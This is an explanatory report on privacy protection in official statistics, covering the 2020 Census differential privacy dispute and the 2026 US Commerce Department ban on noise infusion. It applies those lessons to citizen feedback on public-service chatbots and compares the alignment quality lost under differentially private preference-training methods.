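In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong* (2024), Ruggles still objected that the Bureau had added deliberate error to every population figure below the state level, including those for cities and counties, and he judged the programme a failure. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) is more moderate, holding that confidentiality is important but should not override the public's need for useful data. It also notes that the Bureau published less detail in most of its 2020 tables and withheld some counts for small racial and ethnic groups. Users therefore lost information through these omissions as well as through noise.

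The evidence indicates that the added noise did little or no harm to counts for states and large districts, but often did serious harm to counts for single blocks and small minorities. Those counts also expose people most when published exactly.

### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau released the redistricting data. The state argued that deliberately altered counts would not meet the Bureau's legal duty to give states the figures they need to draw districts. On June 29, a three-judge federal court refused to block the method. The judges held that the state could not yet show harm from data it had not received.

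The case did make the evidence easier to examine. Ruggles and Van Riper write that the Bureau had previously described its attack only in tweets and presentation slides. Its chief scientist, John Abowd, gave a fuller account in statements to the court. Ruggles and Van Riper used the match rates he reported there in their simulation.

Another suit over the 2020 census was still before the courts in October 2026. Representative Byron Donalds and two Florida political groups sued in September 2025 over the count's "statistical methods." A federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline, according to *ICYMI* (Pedroso, 2026), a statement from the National Redistricting Foundation, which funds opponents of the suit. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, lost again on July 7 and appealed to the Supreme Court.

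In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the Court to uphold the dismissal and describes the case as a challenge to imputation, the use of statistical estimates to account for people census workers could not reach. Imputation can change a state's total and therefore its number of House seats. Plaintiffs who want new totals gain little by attacking TopDown because it leaves state totals unchanged. The government was defending the 2020 count in court after the Commerce Department had banned added noise in future statistics.

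Neither case has produced a ruling on whether differential privacy makes a census unlawfully inaccurate. Alabama sued before the data existed, and the trial court concluded that the Florida plaintiffs sued too late.

### A dispute about what census data are

In 2022, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued from fieldwork that the two sides of the controversy disagreed about what census data are. Many users treated the counts as facts about each place, so the Bureau seemed to them to be corrupting a true count. The computer scientists and many of the statisticians saw the counts as estimates that already contained errors from missed people, wrong answers, imputation and swapping. In their view, TopDown replaced one source of error with another that the Bureau could measure.

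This misunderstanding had persisted through earlier censuses because the Bureau published single numbers without showing how uncertain they were. TopDown made the uncertainty visible, and boyd and Sarathy found that this weakened trust in both the data and the Bureau. They concluded that better technology and clearer communication would not restore that trust unless the public also had a more realistic idea of what people can learn from a census.

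The Bureau published TopDown's code and trial data but had kept the details of its 2010 swapping secret, so outsiders could document flaws in the new method but not in the old one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* observes that transparency did not always strengthen trust, and compares the census to other infrastructure that people notice only when it breaks.

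### What carries over to chatbot feedback

A feedback unit that published many exact tables from the same complaints would run the same risk as the Bureau. Suppose one table shows 41 complaints about foreign work periods in a district, and another shows that 40 of them came from people under 80. The other came from someone aged 80 or over, so tables that break down that age group's complaints by marital status and type of fault would describe one person, say a widow. A neighbour who knows that she complained could then learn what her complaint was about.

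The dispute over guessing also suggests that the unit should test its tables by checking what an attacker could learn about people who differ from those around them, such as the few pensioners who worked abroad. An average success rate across all contributors would be of little use, because an attacker can often guess what is typical.

The privacy risk in the census differs from that in voluntary feedback because answering the census is compulsory. An attacker can assume that almost everyone is in the census data, and that the only 68-year-old man listed on a block is the only one living there. If a voluntary feedback file contained one 68-year-old man from a town, he could be any of several who live there. But an attacker who knows that a particular one of them submitted feedback can tell that the record is his.

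The Bureau had to supply population counts for every block, but a feedback unit could choose which tables to publish. It could leave out districts, combine several months, or wait until a fault had drawn 100 complaints. It would not need to keep any totals exact or make its tables add up. It could publish a noisy count of −2 unchanged, which would look odd but avoid the bias from removing negative numbers.

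A count of chatbot errors also doesn't affect anyone's representation in Congress. Developers mainly need to know which fault to fix first, and if one has 300 complaints and another has 90, an error of ten in either number would not change the order. But TopDown works on answers that fit into fixed categories. It could protect a count of complaints about wrong deadlines, and it couldn't be used to release what the widow wrote about her deadline.

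## Why did the US Commerce Department ban added noise in 2026?

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to statistics to protect privacy. The Bureau had used this kind of protection for the 2020 Census and planned to use it again in 2030. Department Administrative Order 216-26 rules out all added noise, from differential privacy to the record swapping that the Bureau had used in census publications since 1990. It leaves only coarsening, which means publishing less detail, and suppression, which means withholding figures. The Department says the ban favours accuracy, while critics expect less useful data, weaker protection or both.

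### What the order forbids

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ranks coarsening first among three categories of method. To coarsen its data, an agency could round 41 complaints to 40, report them as "25 to 50", or combine two districts into one. Suppression is "a last resort", for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness. Noise infusion, which the order defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries, "shall not be used for any statistical product". The order took effect immediately and binds two agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates national income.

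The order doesn't name specific noise techniques, so the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which checks publications before release, had to decide what counts as noise. Under the board's July guidance, as summarised in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), swapping counts as noise, and so does synthetic data if artificial records are the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or to test code.

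They may also use probabilistic rounding, though not for the 2030 Census and only with approval for each product. For example, this method might turn a count of 7 into 5 with 60% probability and into 10 with 40% probability, which keeps the average at 7. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the Bureau permits random methods that leave the underlying records intact. This barely distinguishes the permitted methods from TopDown, the Bureau's 2020 algorithm, which also left the confidential records intact and added noise only to the counts.

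According to the Census Bureau's August article *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the ban does not apply to past products, so the 2020 Census results will stay as they are. Staff can keep using internal files that already contain noise if they add no more. Outside researchers who analyse confidential data in the government's secure research centres may still protect their results with noise. Bureau employees may do the same in conference talks, journal articles and working papers if they include a disclaimer that the views are their own. One series on jobs and employers will also keep its noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their data-sharing agreements.

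### Accuracy, trust and citizenship

The order makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective" but does not explain why noise conflicts with that goal. Bureau leaders gave their reasons at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2. Hart reports that George Cook, the acting director, called the order "a fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau would publish more or less what it had collected. The leaders argued that noise damages trust because it changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. Readers can notice an age range produced by coarsening or a cell left empty by suppression, but they cannot tell how much noise a particular number contains.

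The argument about trust has some support. In their fieldwork, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy found that visible uncertainty had weakened confidence in the 2020 data. The argument about accuracy is weaker, since Christopher Kenny and colleagues found TopDown about as accurate as the swapping it replaced. Jarosz and colleagues, who took notes at the session, write that the officials offered anecdotes but no robust research.

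Bureau leaders also argued that balancing accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy decision that publicly accountable officials should make. Hart, head of the non-profit Data Foundation, supported part of this argument from the floor. He said Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, when it is really a decision about how much risk to accept. This is a fair criticism of how the Bureau set its privacy budget for 2020.

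The Center for Renewing America, a policy organisation founded by Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, had a more controversial objection to noise. Its explainer on the 2020 Census argued that, even with a citizenship question, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the Bureau used differential privacy. Dwork (2026) quotes this sentence in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading researchers. They point out that Title 13 requires the Bureau to hide the status of individuals in its publications. The sentence may be a careless way of asking for accurate local counts of citizens, but taken literally it describes a disclosure that would be a crime.

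The quotation is evidence of what an influential ally of the administration wanted, but it does not establish the Department's motive. Cook said that the Bureau still interpreted Title 13 the same way and that the law still forbids publications from which someone could reconstruct individual records.

Another argument against noise, made by the plaintiffs in the Florida lawsuit over the 2020 count, was that differential privacy had shifted House seats from Republican-led to Democratic-led states, according to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). This was wrong because the Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine those seats.

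### Objections to the ban

Many critics accept that the Department may put accuracy first, but they object that it also chose the method. At least three speakers at the Boston session said the choice of method was a technical decision for the agencies' own experts. If the Department had instead set a limit on error, statisticians could have compared noise and coarsening and used whichever lost less information.

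The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) argues that the order does not guarantee more accurate data, because rounding also introduces error. A small calculation supports this. If an agency rounds counts to the nearest 5, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 1. The advantage of rounding is that its error never exceeds 2 in either direction, whereas noise is occasionally much larger.

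But rounding does not limit what a well-informed reader can learn. Suppose a neighbour knows that seven people complained to the pension office and wants to know whether the widow was the eighth. The published figure would be 10 if she complained and 5 if she didn't, so the neighbour would know for certain. With the noise, the published figure could raise the neighbour's odds that she complained by a factor of at most 2.72.

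Coarsening can also make figures useless for local decisions. The Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data* gives the example of someone who wants to open a brewery in a particular county. Without noise, an agency might publish the number of brewery workers only for the whole state. A slightly inaccurate county figure would be more helpful. Federal agencies have long used coarsening, but generally in combination with other methods (Population Reference Bureau, 2026).

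The procedure was also unusual. The Department gave the public no opportunity to comment, and Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports no known precedent for an order that overrides the agencies' expertise in this way. Dwork and the co-signers say the Department bypassed legally required procedures. The Department maintains that the order was a policy choice it could make internally. No court has settled the question, and as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the order itself. A later Secretary of Commerce could presumably withdraw the order as quickly as the Department issued it.

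### Delays and lost detail

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, housing and health insurance. The Bureau usually publishes one-year estimates for areas with at least 65,000 people in September. On August 4 it postponed the 2025 estimates without setting a new date while it looked for methods that complied with the order. In a letter to the Secretary of Commerce on September 4, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, warned that communities and businesses needed the data to plan. The Bureau released the estimates on October 29, about six weeks later than usual.

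The five-year estimates, which cover even the smallest places, normally appear in December. On December 4, 2026, the Census Bureau postponed them to January 2027 in a statement that did not link the new date to the order. These estimates will combine four years of data protected under the old rules with one year protected under the new ones. Quinterno (2026) warns in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that the mixture may make them less accurate and harder to use. The first fully compliant five-year release will cover 2025 to 2029.

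For the 2030 Census, the Bureau has had to replace a research plan that assumed it would use noise. It intends to publish a demonstration product in mid-2027, and public feedback on it will inform the Bureau's decisions in 2028. The product will include a simulated version of the confidential census file, so outside researchers can compare protected results with unprotected ones.

The demonstration will probably show less detail for small areas. The 1980 redistricting file was the last one without noise, and it had less information on race, no figures for people of voting age, and block-level data for only some areas. Bureau leaders reminded the Boston audience of this when they discussed 2030. According to APDU, 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be difficult to publish safely. A school district that needs the number of children at each age might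 receive only five- or ten-year age groups.

The most serious loss would come from removing questions from the census. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents use the order to justify removing race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 form. Fewer questions would make the results easier to protect, but even researchers with secure access would have no census answers on those topics. Jarosz and colleagues consider the order a pretext for this change, though the documents do not show whether the plan came before the privacy problem or resulted from it.

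Other products will change less. Most of the Census Bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression, and its leaders said they were not discontinuing any series. BEA dropped noise from a report on foreign investment six days after the order. The Census Bureau is still looking for a way to replace noise in County Business Patterns, its local statistics on employers.

### How overlapping totals reveal one firm

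Dwork and the co-signers argue that coarsening can fail to protect confidentiality even when it removes useful detail. They imagine a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. A table of employees by town and industry would describe single firms, so the agency publishes only totals for each town and each industry. The numbers here are invented:

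| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| South Bend | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Published total | 42 | 13 | |

The four inner numbers remain secret. From the totals, an outsider can work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 7 and 20 employees. But the owner of the South Bend brewery knows that it employs 30 people, and can subtract 30 from the total of 42 to learn that the North Bend brewery employs 12.

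In the example, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. Suppose another table gives the total for publicly owned beer businesses, which is 17. An outsider can now find the brewery's figure as well:

1. Subtract the bottling total from the North Bend total: 20 − 13 = 7. The North Bend bottling company is in both totals, so it cancels out. The brewery therefore has 7 more employees than the South Bend bottling company.
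2. Add this difference to the total for the publicly owned firms: 17 + 7 = 24. This is twice the brewery's workforce.
3. Divide by 2, which gives 12.

The other three numbers can be found by subtraction. Every published total covers two firms, so someone checking each figure separately would find nothing wrong.

A careful agency could spot the problem by checking the tables together. It could then withhold the ownership total, or round all five totals to the nearest 5, which would leave any figure from 7 to 13 possible for the brewery. The example shows that the agency has to consider every overlapping table, including those it publishes later, but it doesn't prove that coarsening always fails. Suppression has the same difficulty. If a table shows exact row and column totals, hiding one cell usually requires hiding at least three others, and Quinterno describes how this can spread gaps from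 one table to the next.

One of the banned methods, input noise infusion, avoids much of this checking. The Bureau, which has used it for its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002, changes each firm's figures before adding them up. If it changed the North Bend brewery's employee count to 13, the affected totals would become 21, 43 and 18. Anyone who solved the equations would get 13, which is close to the confidential number but not equal to it.

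### The same failure with chatbot votes

A feedback unit could make this mistake with votes on a chatbot's answers. Suppose it publishes the number of thumbs-down votes by region and by topic, but not for each topic within a region, because some of those groups are very small. The true figures are:

| | Pensions | Housing | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| South | 22 | 12 | 34 |
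| Published total | 23 | 26 | |

The operator has also introduced a new version of the chatbot for pension questions in the North and housing questions in the South. To help developers judge it, the unit publishes the new version's total thumbs-down votes, which is 13. The calculation is the same as for the brewery: 15 − 26 + 13 = 2, and half is 1. A reader now knows that pension answers in the North received exactly one thumbs-down.

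If the unit also published the number of people who voted in each of these five groups, the reader could use the same method to learn how many people in the North had rated a pension answer. If the result was one, a neighbour who knew that the widow had rated an answer about her pension would learn that she disliked it.

A minimum size, such as ten votes, would not have prevented the disclosure, because all five totals of thumbs-down votes are above ten. The unit could leave out the figure for the new version, or wait until more people in the North had voted.

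If the service used differential privacy instead, Laplace noise at ε = 1 would need a scale of 3, because the widow's vote counts towards three totals (her region, her topic and the new version). Each total would then have a typical error of about 4 votes. Someone who solved the equations would still have an error of about 3 votes, far too large to distinguish 0 from 1. But an error of 4 is also large for a total of 15, so a small service would do better to publish fewer tables.

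The order binds only the Census Bureau and BEA, so it would not prevent most public bodies from making that choice. It could still influence them. APDU notes that other agencies have often adopted methods the Census Bureau developed, and the bureau's research on noise may now slow down.

### Would a trained model be a "statistical product"?

The order does not mention models or define "statistical product". Jarosz and colleagues take a definition from Statistical Policy Directive 4, a federal rule on the release of statistics. The definition covers information made available for public use that serves to "describe, estimate, forecast, or analyze the characteristics of groups". Whether a model trained on confidential feedback meets this definition depends on what the model does and who receives it.

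A published reward model can reasonably be considered a statistical product, because it estimates which answers people prefer and anyone who downloads its weights can use it. The Bureau reads the order broadly, as covering "any information produced by our staff or contractors" from data that Title 13 protects. The Bureau's treatment of synthetic data also supports this view, since a language model trained on citizens' messages can generate artificial messages that resemble them, much as a synthetic dataset contains records of artificial people.

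As with CIPSEA, the case for applying the order is weaker for a chatbot trained with direct preference optimization, because the chatbot does not describe the people whose votes shaped it. The order's wording also fits tables better than models, since it defines coarsening as reducing the detail of "published statistics". An agency could round a model's weights, but this would not reliably remove what the model had memorised.

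A reward model that only a ministry's developers received might also fall outside the order, because it would not be publicly available. The order expressly exempts data that the Census Bureau, BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share with one another under certain laws. A lawyer could argue from this exemption that other transfers count as dissemination, although the directive's definition suggests otherwise.

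If the order covers models, it probably also bans differentially private training, because Bureau leaders said the ban includes "formally private methods", which include DP-SGD. One could argue that the order permits DP-SGD because it defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset, and DP-SGD adds noise to the training steps, not the dataset.

One clause of the order bars interpreting it in a way that conflicts with any law. If only noise could make a model safe enough to publish under Title 13, the Bureau might cite that clause to justify adding noise. But the Bureau could obey both the order and Title 13 by keeping the model private, so the clause probably doesn't allow it to publish with noise.

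The order more clearly exempts work that another agency pays for, as long as the product uses no data covered by the confidentiality laws it lists. The Census Bureau could therefore train a model for a pension agency on that agency's own chatbot feedback and add noise during training. If the bureau collected the feedback itself under Title 13 and published the model as an official product, it probably could not add noise. It could instead replace exact dates and places with broader ones before training, or remove unusual messages such as the widow's.

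## How much alignment quality does privacy cost?

Training a public service's chatbot with differential privacy usually makes it worse than training it on the same feedback without that protection. How much worse depends mainly on what the service protects and where it adds noise. Researchers have tested four main approaches on alignment data.

| Method | What it protects | Where the noise goes |
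|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | The whole record: question, responses and vote | Every parameter in training |
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One vote | The size and direction of that vote's effect |
| DPPrefSyn (Gao and Yang) | The whole record | A few very small reward models |
| AUP-RLHF (Zhang and colleagues) | All of one person's votes | The last layer of a reward model |

The results are hard to compare because the teams used different measures. Reward accuracy is the share of unseen response pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The reward margin is the average gap between the two responses' rewards. The win rate is how often a judge model prefers the chatbot's response to a reference response.

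### Protecting the whole record

DP-SGD limits each record's effect on the model and adds noise at every training step, so it protects the widow's question as well as her vote. Jiang and colleagues combined it with direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. They used Anthropic-HH, a public set of about 161,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful response.

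At ε = 16, the model reached a reward accuracy of 55% and a reward margin of 0.01, compared with 64% and 0.39 without privacy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.01 predicts the right vote 50.2% of the time, so the model had learned almost nothing from the comparisons. The privacy guarantee was also very weak, because an ε of 16 lets the odds about a record rise by a factor of almost nine million. Training took six times as long as usual, and changing the clipping limit made no clear difference.

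Gao and Yang had much better results with DP-SGD on the same comparisons. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, and asked GPT-4o to compare its responses with the ones people had preferred. The win rate was 36.7% at ε = 4 and 38.7% without privacy. Most of the improvement came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate the preferred responses and its win rate rose from 12% to about 31%. DPO then added 5.5 points with privacy and 6.7 without, so privacy reduced the gain from the comparisons by about a fifth.

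Tuning probably explains part of the difference between the two teams' results. Gao and Yang tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and chose one for DPO that was 20 times the rate Jiang and colleagues give for their experiments. They also went through the data three times instead of once. An operator with confidential data could not tune so freely, because every trial run uses the records again and, under strict accounting, counts against the privacy budget.

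The loss was larger with less data, which is what a new public service would have. On the 14,167 OpenAssistant comparisons, the win rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 59.1% without privacy to 45.8% at ε = 4. The noise also added little measurable protection. The AUC of the membership inference attack fell only from 70% to 62% on Llama-3-8B and from 74% to 70% on Qwen-3-4B.

A better training algorithm might recover some of the alignment quality lost to privacy. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plain updates of DP-SGD with a private version of AdamW, an optimiser that developers often use for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and its square, and takes smaller steps where the gradient varies widely. Privacy noise inflates the squares, so the private version subtracts the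 expected increase.

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO and ε = 3, the new method scored an average of 1.88 on a separate reward model, against 1.69 for DP-SGD. An adaptive optimiser may well help, but this experiment is a poor guide to how much. The private model scored slightly higher than the same model trained without privacy, some numbers in the text differ from those in the table, and each score is an average over only 300 prompts. Even at ε = 0, where the training data cannot influence the result, the two optimisers' scores differ by 0.07, more than a third of the gap at ε = 3.

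An operator can also confine the noise to one stage of training. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply differential privacy only while training the reward model, then use that model to train the chatbot. They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the ordinary statistical error. In tests on Anthropic-HH with Gemma-2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter model, their method outperformed earlier private methods at every privacy budget they tried.

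This division suits a statistical unit that trains a reward model and gives it to the chatbot's developers, as long as the developers do not reuse citizens' questions as prompts. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) is early work on protecting prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Protecting only the vote

Privacy reduces alignment quality much less if the questions and responses are already public and only the votes are secret. Jiang and colleagues call this weaker guarantee preference privacy. It requires that reversing the vote in a record, while keeping the question and responses the same, make no output more than e^ε times as likely.

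Their method, PrivDPO, relies on a property of the DPO formula. Suppose the widow prefers response A to response B. Ordinary DPO adjusts the model to make A more likely relative to B, and the size of the adjustment is proportional to ψ, the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite vote. At the start of training ψ is 0.5, so the step is 0.5 towards A. If she had preferred B, the step would have been 0.5 towards B. The text of the question and responses determines everything else about the adjustment, so PrivDPO needs to disguise only this one number. It replaces ψ with:

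- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

At ε = 1, the widow's vote for A produces a step of 1.08, towards A with probability 73.1% and towards B with probability 26.9%. The average step is (0.731 − 0.269) × 1.08 = 0.5 towards A, the same as in ordinary DPO. A vote for B would produce the same two steps with the probabilities swapped. Someone who saw the step could therefore raise their estimate of the odds that she voted for A by a factor of at most 2.72.

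Any single step may move the model in the wrong direction, but the errors tend to cancel over many votes. The program multiplies each record's loss by a random factor. Unlike DP-SGD, it doesn't have to calculate and store a separate gradient for each record, and training takes hardly any longer than usual.

Jiang and colleagues also had to change the imitation stage that comes before DPO. Developers normally train on the preferred response alone, but this would reveal the vote, so the researchers trained equally on both responses.

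The table gives reward accuracy on Anthropic-HH. Plain randomised response flips some votes at random and then trains as if none had been flipped.

| Model | Randomised response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.8% | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 62.7% | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

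At ε = 1, PrivDPO kept 92% of Qwen's improvement over guessing, and randomised response kept 70%. PrivDPO's remaining gap of 1.2 points is close to the roughly one-point variation Jiang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. At ε = 0.5, the loss was easier to see. GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's responses over those of ordinary DPO 48.7% of the time for Qwen, 42.7% for Llama and 40.2% for Pythia, where 50% would mean no loss.

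PrivDPO also worked on larger models. At ε = 0.5, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached a reward accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 55.5% for randomised response. The comparison across sizes does not include reward accuracy for ordinary DPO above three billion parameters, so it does not show how much accuracy the larger models lost because of privacy.

Randomised response did badly here partly because the researchers did not correct for the flipped votes. Chowdhury and colleagues had already shown how to correct for them in reward models, by subtracting part of the loss for the opposite vote. With this correction applied to DPO at ε = 1, a reported vote for A produces a step of 0.731ψ + 0.269(1 − ψ), or 0.462ψ + 0.269. Dividing by 0.462 gives ψ + 0.58, which is PrivDPO's step. The same holds for a reported vote for B.

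A citizen's phone could flip the vote before sending it, and a correctly trained chatbot should be about as good as with PrivDPO. The operator could also go through the flipped votes several times without further loss of privacy. PrivDPO, by contrast, draws new random numbers on each pass, so three passes at ε = 1 add up to a total privacy loss of ε = 3. Jiang and colleagues did not test the corrected version.

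With very large datasets, protecting votes may barely reduce alignment quality. In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) prove that an algorithm's expected loss from choosing inferior responses shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. Protecting the votes does not slow this rate once there are enough of them. The proof also assumes a fixed list of situations and responses and a simple reward formula, so it offers little reassurance to a service with a few hundred votes and new questions every day.

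Vote-only protection suits political and moral opinions because the questions can be public while the answers are sensitive. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) tested this on the World Values Survey and on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from many countries. Protecting only the answers gave better alignment and faster training than protecting whole records. The tests covered only how well the models predicted preferences, not how they behaved in other tasks.

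Protecting only the vote is not enough for a service that trains on citizens' own questions. PrivDPO would feed the widow's message into training unchanged, and even an ε close to zero would not stop the model from memorising it. Jiang and colleagues say that their method is insufficient when prompts are sensitive. The method would work for a panel that votes on questions written by the service's staff.

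### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

DPPrefSyn, the method of Gao and Yang, protects the question too, by keeping citizens' records out of the chatbot's training. It uses them only to learn what kinds of response people like, then creates new comparisons that reflect those tastes. In the main experiments it worked as follows:

1. Software converts each question and its preferred response into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents their meaning. It does the same with the rejected response and subtracts one list from the other. The difference represents what the person liked better.
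2. A differentially private procedure reduces each difference to 20 numbers, and another sorts the records into five clusters of similar tastes.
3. DP-SGD trains a separate reward model for each cluster. Each model has only 20 weights.
4. An open language model writes five responses to each of a large number of public questions.
5. For each question, the program picks a cluster at random, giving larger clusters a greater chance. That cluster's reward model scores the five responses, and the best and worst become a synthetic pair. The program drops the pair if their scores are too close.
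6. Developers train the chatbot on the synthetic pairs in the usual way.

Of a total ε of 4, the reduction to 20 numbers and the clustering each use 0.5, which leaves 3 for the reward models. Later steps are post-processing, so developers can train any number of chatbots on the synthetic pairs without weakening the privacy guarantee.

The method needs little noise because the reward models are small. Settings that add noise of length 32 to each training step of a billion-parameter model would add noise of length about 0.004 for a model with 20 weights. Small models can also be accurate enough. On Anthropic-HH, a reward model of this simple kind predicted 66% of people's choices, while a fully trained GPT-2 predicted 62%.

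The table shows win rates for Pythia-2.8B after training on real or synthetic comparisons. TL;DR is a public set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Dataset | Base model | Real data, no privacy | Real data, ε = 4 | Synthetic data, ε = 4 | Synthetic data, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Anthropic-HH | 12.1% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
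| TL;DR | 11.6% | 64.5% | 63.0% | 68.6% | 72.2% |

Private training on synthetic data beat ordinary training on real data in all three cases. The improvement came from Pythia learning to imitate synthetic responses written by LLaMA-7B-chat, a stronger model, and not from privacy. On Anthropic-HH, the imitation stage alone brought the win rate to 55.0%, and the comparisons added only 1.6 points. The difference between the last two columns, which is 0.5, 1.0 and 3.6 points, is a fairer measure of how much privacy lowers quality.

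The choice of model to write the responses can matter more than privacy. Gao and Yang trained three newer chatbots on OpenAssistant, using two different models as writers:

| Chatbot | Real data, no privacy | Real data, ε = 4 | Synthetic data, Qwen-3-4B as writer, ε = 4 | Synthetic data, Llama-3-8B as writer, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 59.41% | 54.92% | 86.52% | 51.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.85% | 30.06% | 36.24% | 36.01% |
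| Llama-3-8B | 59.13% | 45.79% | 60.25% | 42.28% |

Synthetic data generated by Llama did worse than ordinary private training on two of the three chatbots, but data generated by Qwen did better than non-private training on all three.

Two further experiments tested whether DPPrefSyn has any advantage besides better questions and responses. Both used Pythia and OpenAssistant at ε = 4, where ordinary private training had reached a win rate of 6.1% and DPPrefSyn 11.9%. DPPrefSyn still reached 10.4% when it used the dataset's own questions instead of the public ones. When Gao and Yang gave ordinary private training new responses from LLaMA-7B-chat, its win rate rose to 9.5%, so better responses explain 3.4 points of the original 5.7-point difference. The other 2.3 points may come from adding noise to small reward models instead of to a whole chatbot.

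These experiments do not show how much people's votes contributed, because the comparison at ε = 0 is a base model with no extra training. A more revealing comparison would be a chatbot trained on the same LLaMA responses, with the better ones chosen without private data, for example by a public reward model. If that chatbot worked equally well, a government would have no reason to collect the votes.

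DPPrefSyn is also better at learning preferences than facts. Its reward models might learn from thousands of pension conversations that people prefer responses that name a form over ones that recommend a lawyer. They could not learn how years of work in Norway affect a survivor's pension, and the public questions might never mention it. All the tests were in English, so a service in another language would also need to check that its writing model was good enough in that language.

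### Protecting everything one person contributed

A privacy guarantee that covers each vote separately can become very weak for someone who votes often. AUP-RLHF, from Zhang and colleagues, protects all of a person's votes together, but it treats the questions and responses as public.

The method trains a reward model in rounds, each time drawing a batch of people and averaging the gradients from each person's votes. Averaging over many votes usually reduces variation, so most people's averages should lie close together. The program runs a noisy check of this and stops training if the averages are too spread out. Otherwise, it removes people whose averages are unlike most others, takes the mean of the rest and adds noise. The remaining averages lie within a known distance of one another, so replacing one person's votes can move the mean only slightly, and less noise is needed to hide the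 change.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR with 1,800 users who contributed 50 votes each. They trained the reward model's last layer, then used it in reinforcement learning with Gemma-2-2B. At ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred the result to the model before reinforcement learning only 39% of the time, so training on the votes had made the chatbot worse. At ε = 8 the win rate rose to 63%, but the privacy guarantee at that setting is weak. The other person-level methods tested did worse at both settings.

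Protecting a whole person reduced alignment quality much more than protecting one vote, even though neither experiment protected the text. The size of the difference is uncertain because the experiments used different datasets and measures.

An operator can preserve more alignment quality by collecting a few votes from each of many people. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at ε = 3, their method needs noise of 0.14 when each person contributes five votes and 0.46 when each contributes 50. They attribute the increase to having fewer people in each batch, since the total number of votes is fixed. The simpler method of clipping each person's average gradient needs 0.73 and 1.18. Every simulated user contributed the same number of votes, but a real service has many people who vote once and a few who vote every day. It would have to discard some of the frequent voters' contributions or add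 more noise.

### Which users lose most

Training on pooled feedback can favour the majority even without privacy protections. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that recommendation systems amplified majority tastes when they combined everyone's feedback, and warns that alignment could have the same effect. Private training can worsen this because the noise added for privacy obscures small groups first, as it did in the 2020 Census.

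Suppose a Swiss service receives 10,000 votes on whether people prefer formal or informal answers, and 100 of them come from speakers of Romansh, the country's smallest national language. If phones randomly flip some votes to protect privacy at ε = 1, and true opinion is close to evenly divided, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for the other 9,900 voters and 10.8 points for the Romansh speakers. The service could estimate the larger group's preference fairly precisely but would have only a rough estimate for Romansh speakers.

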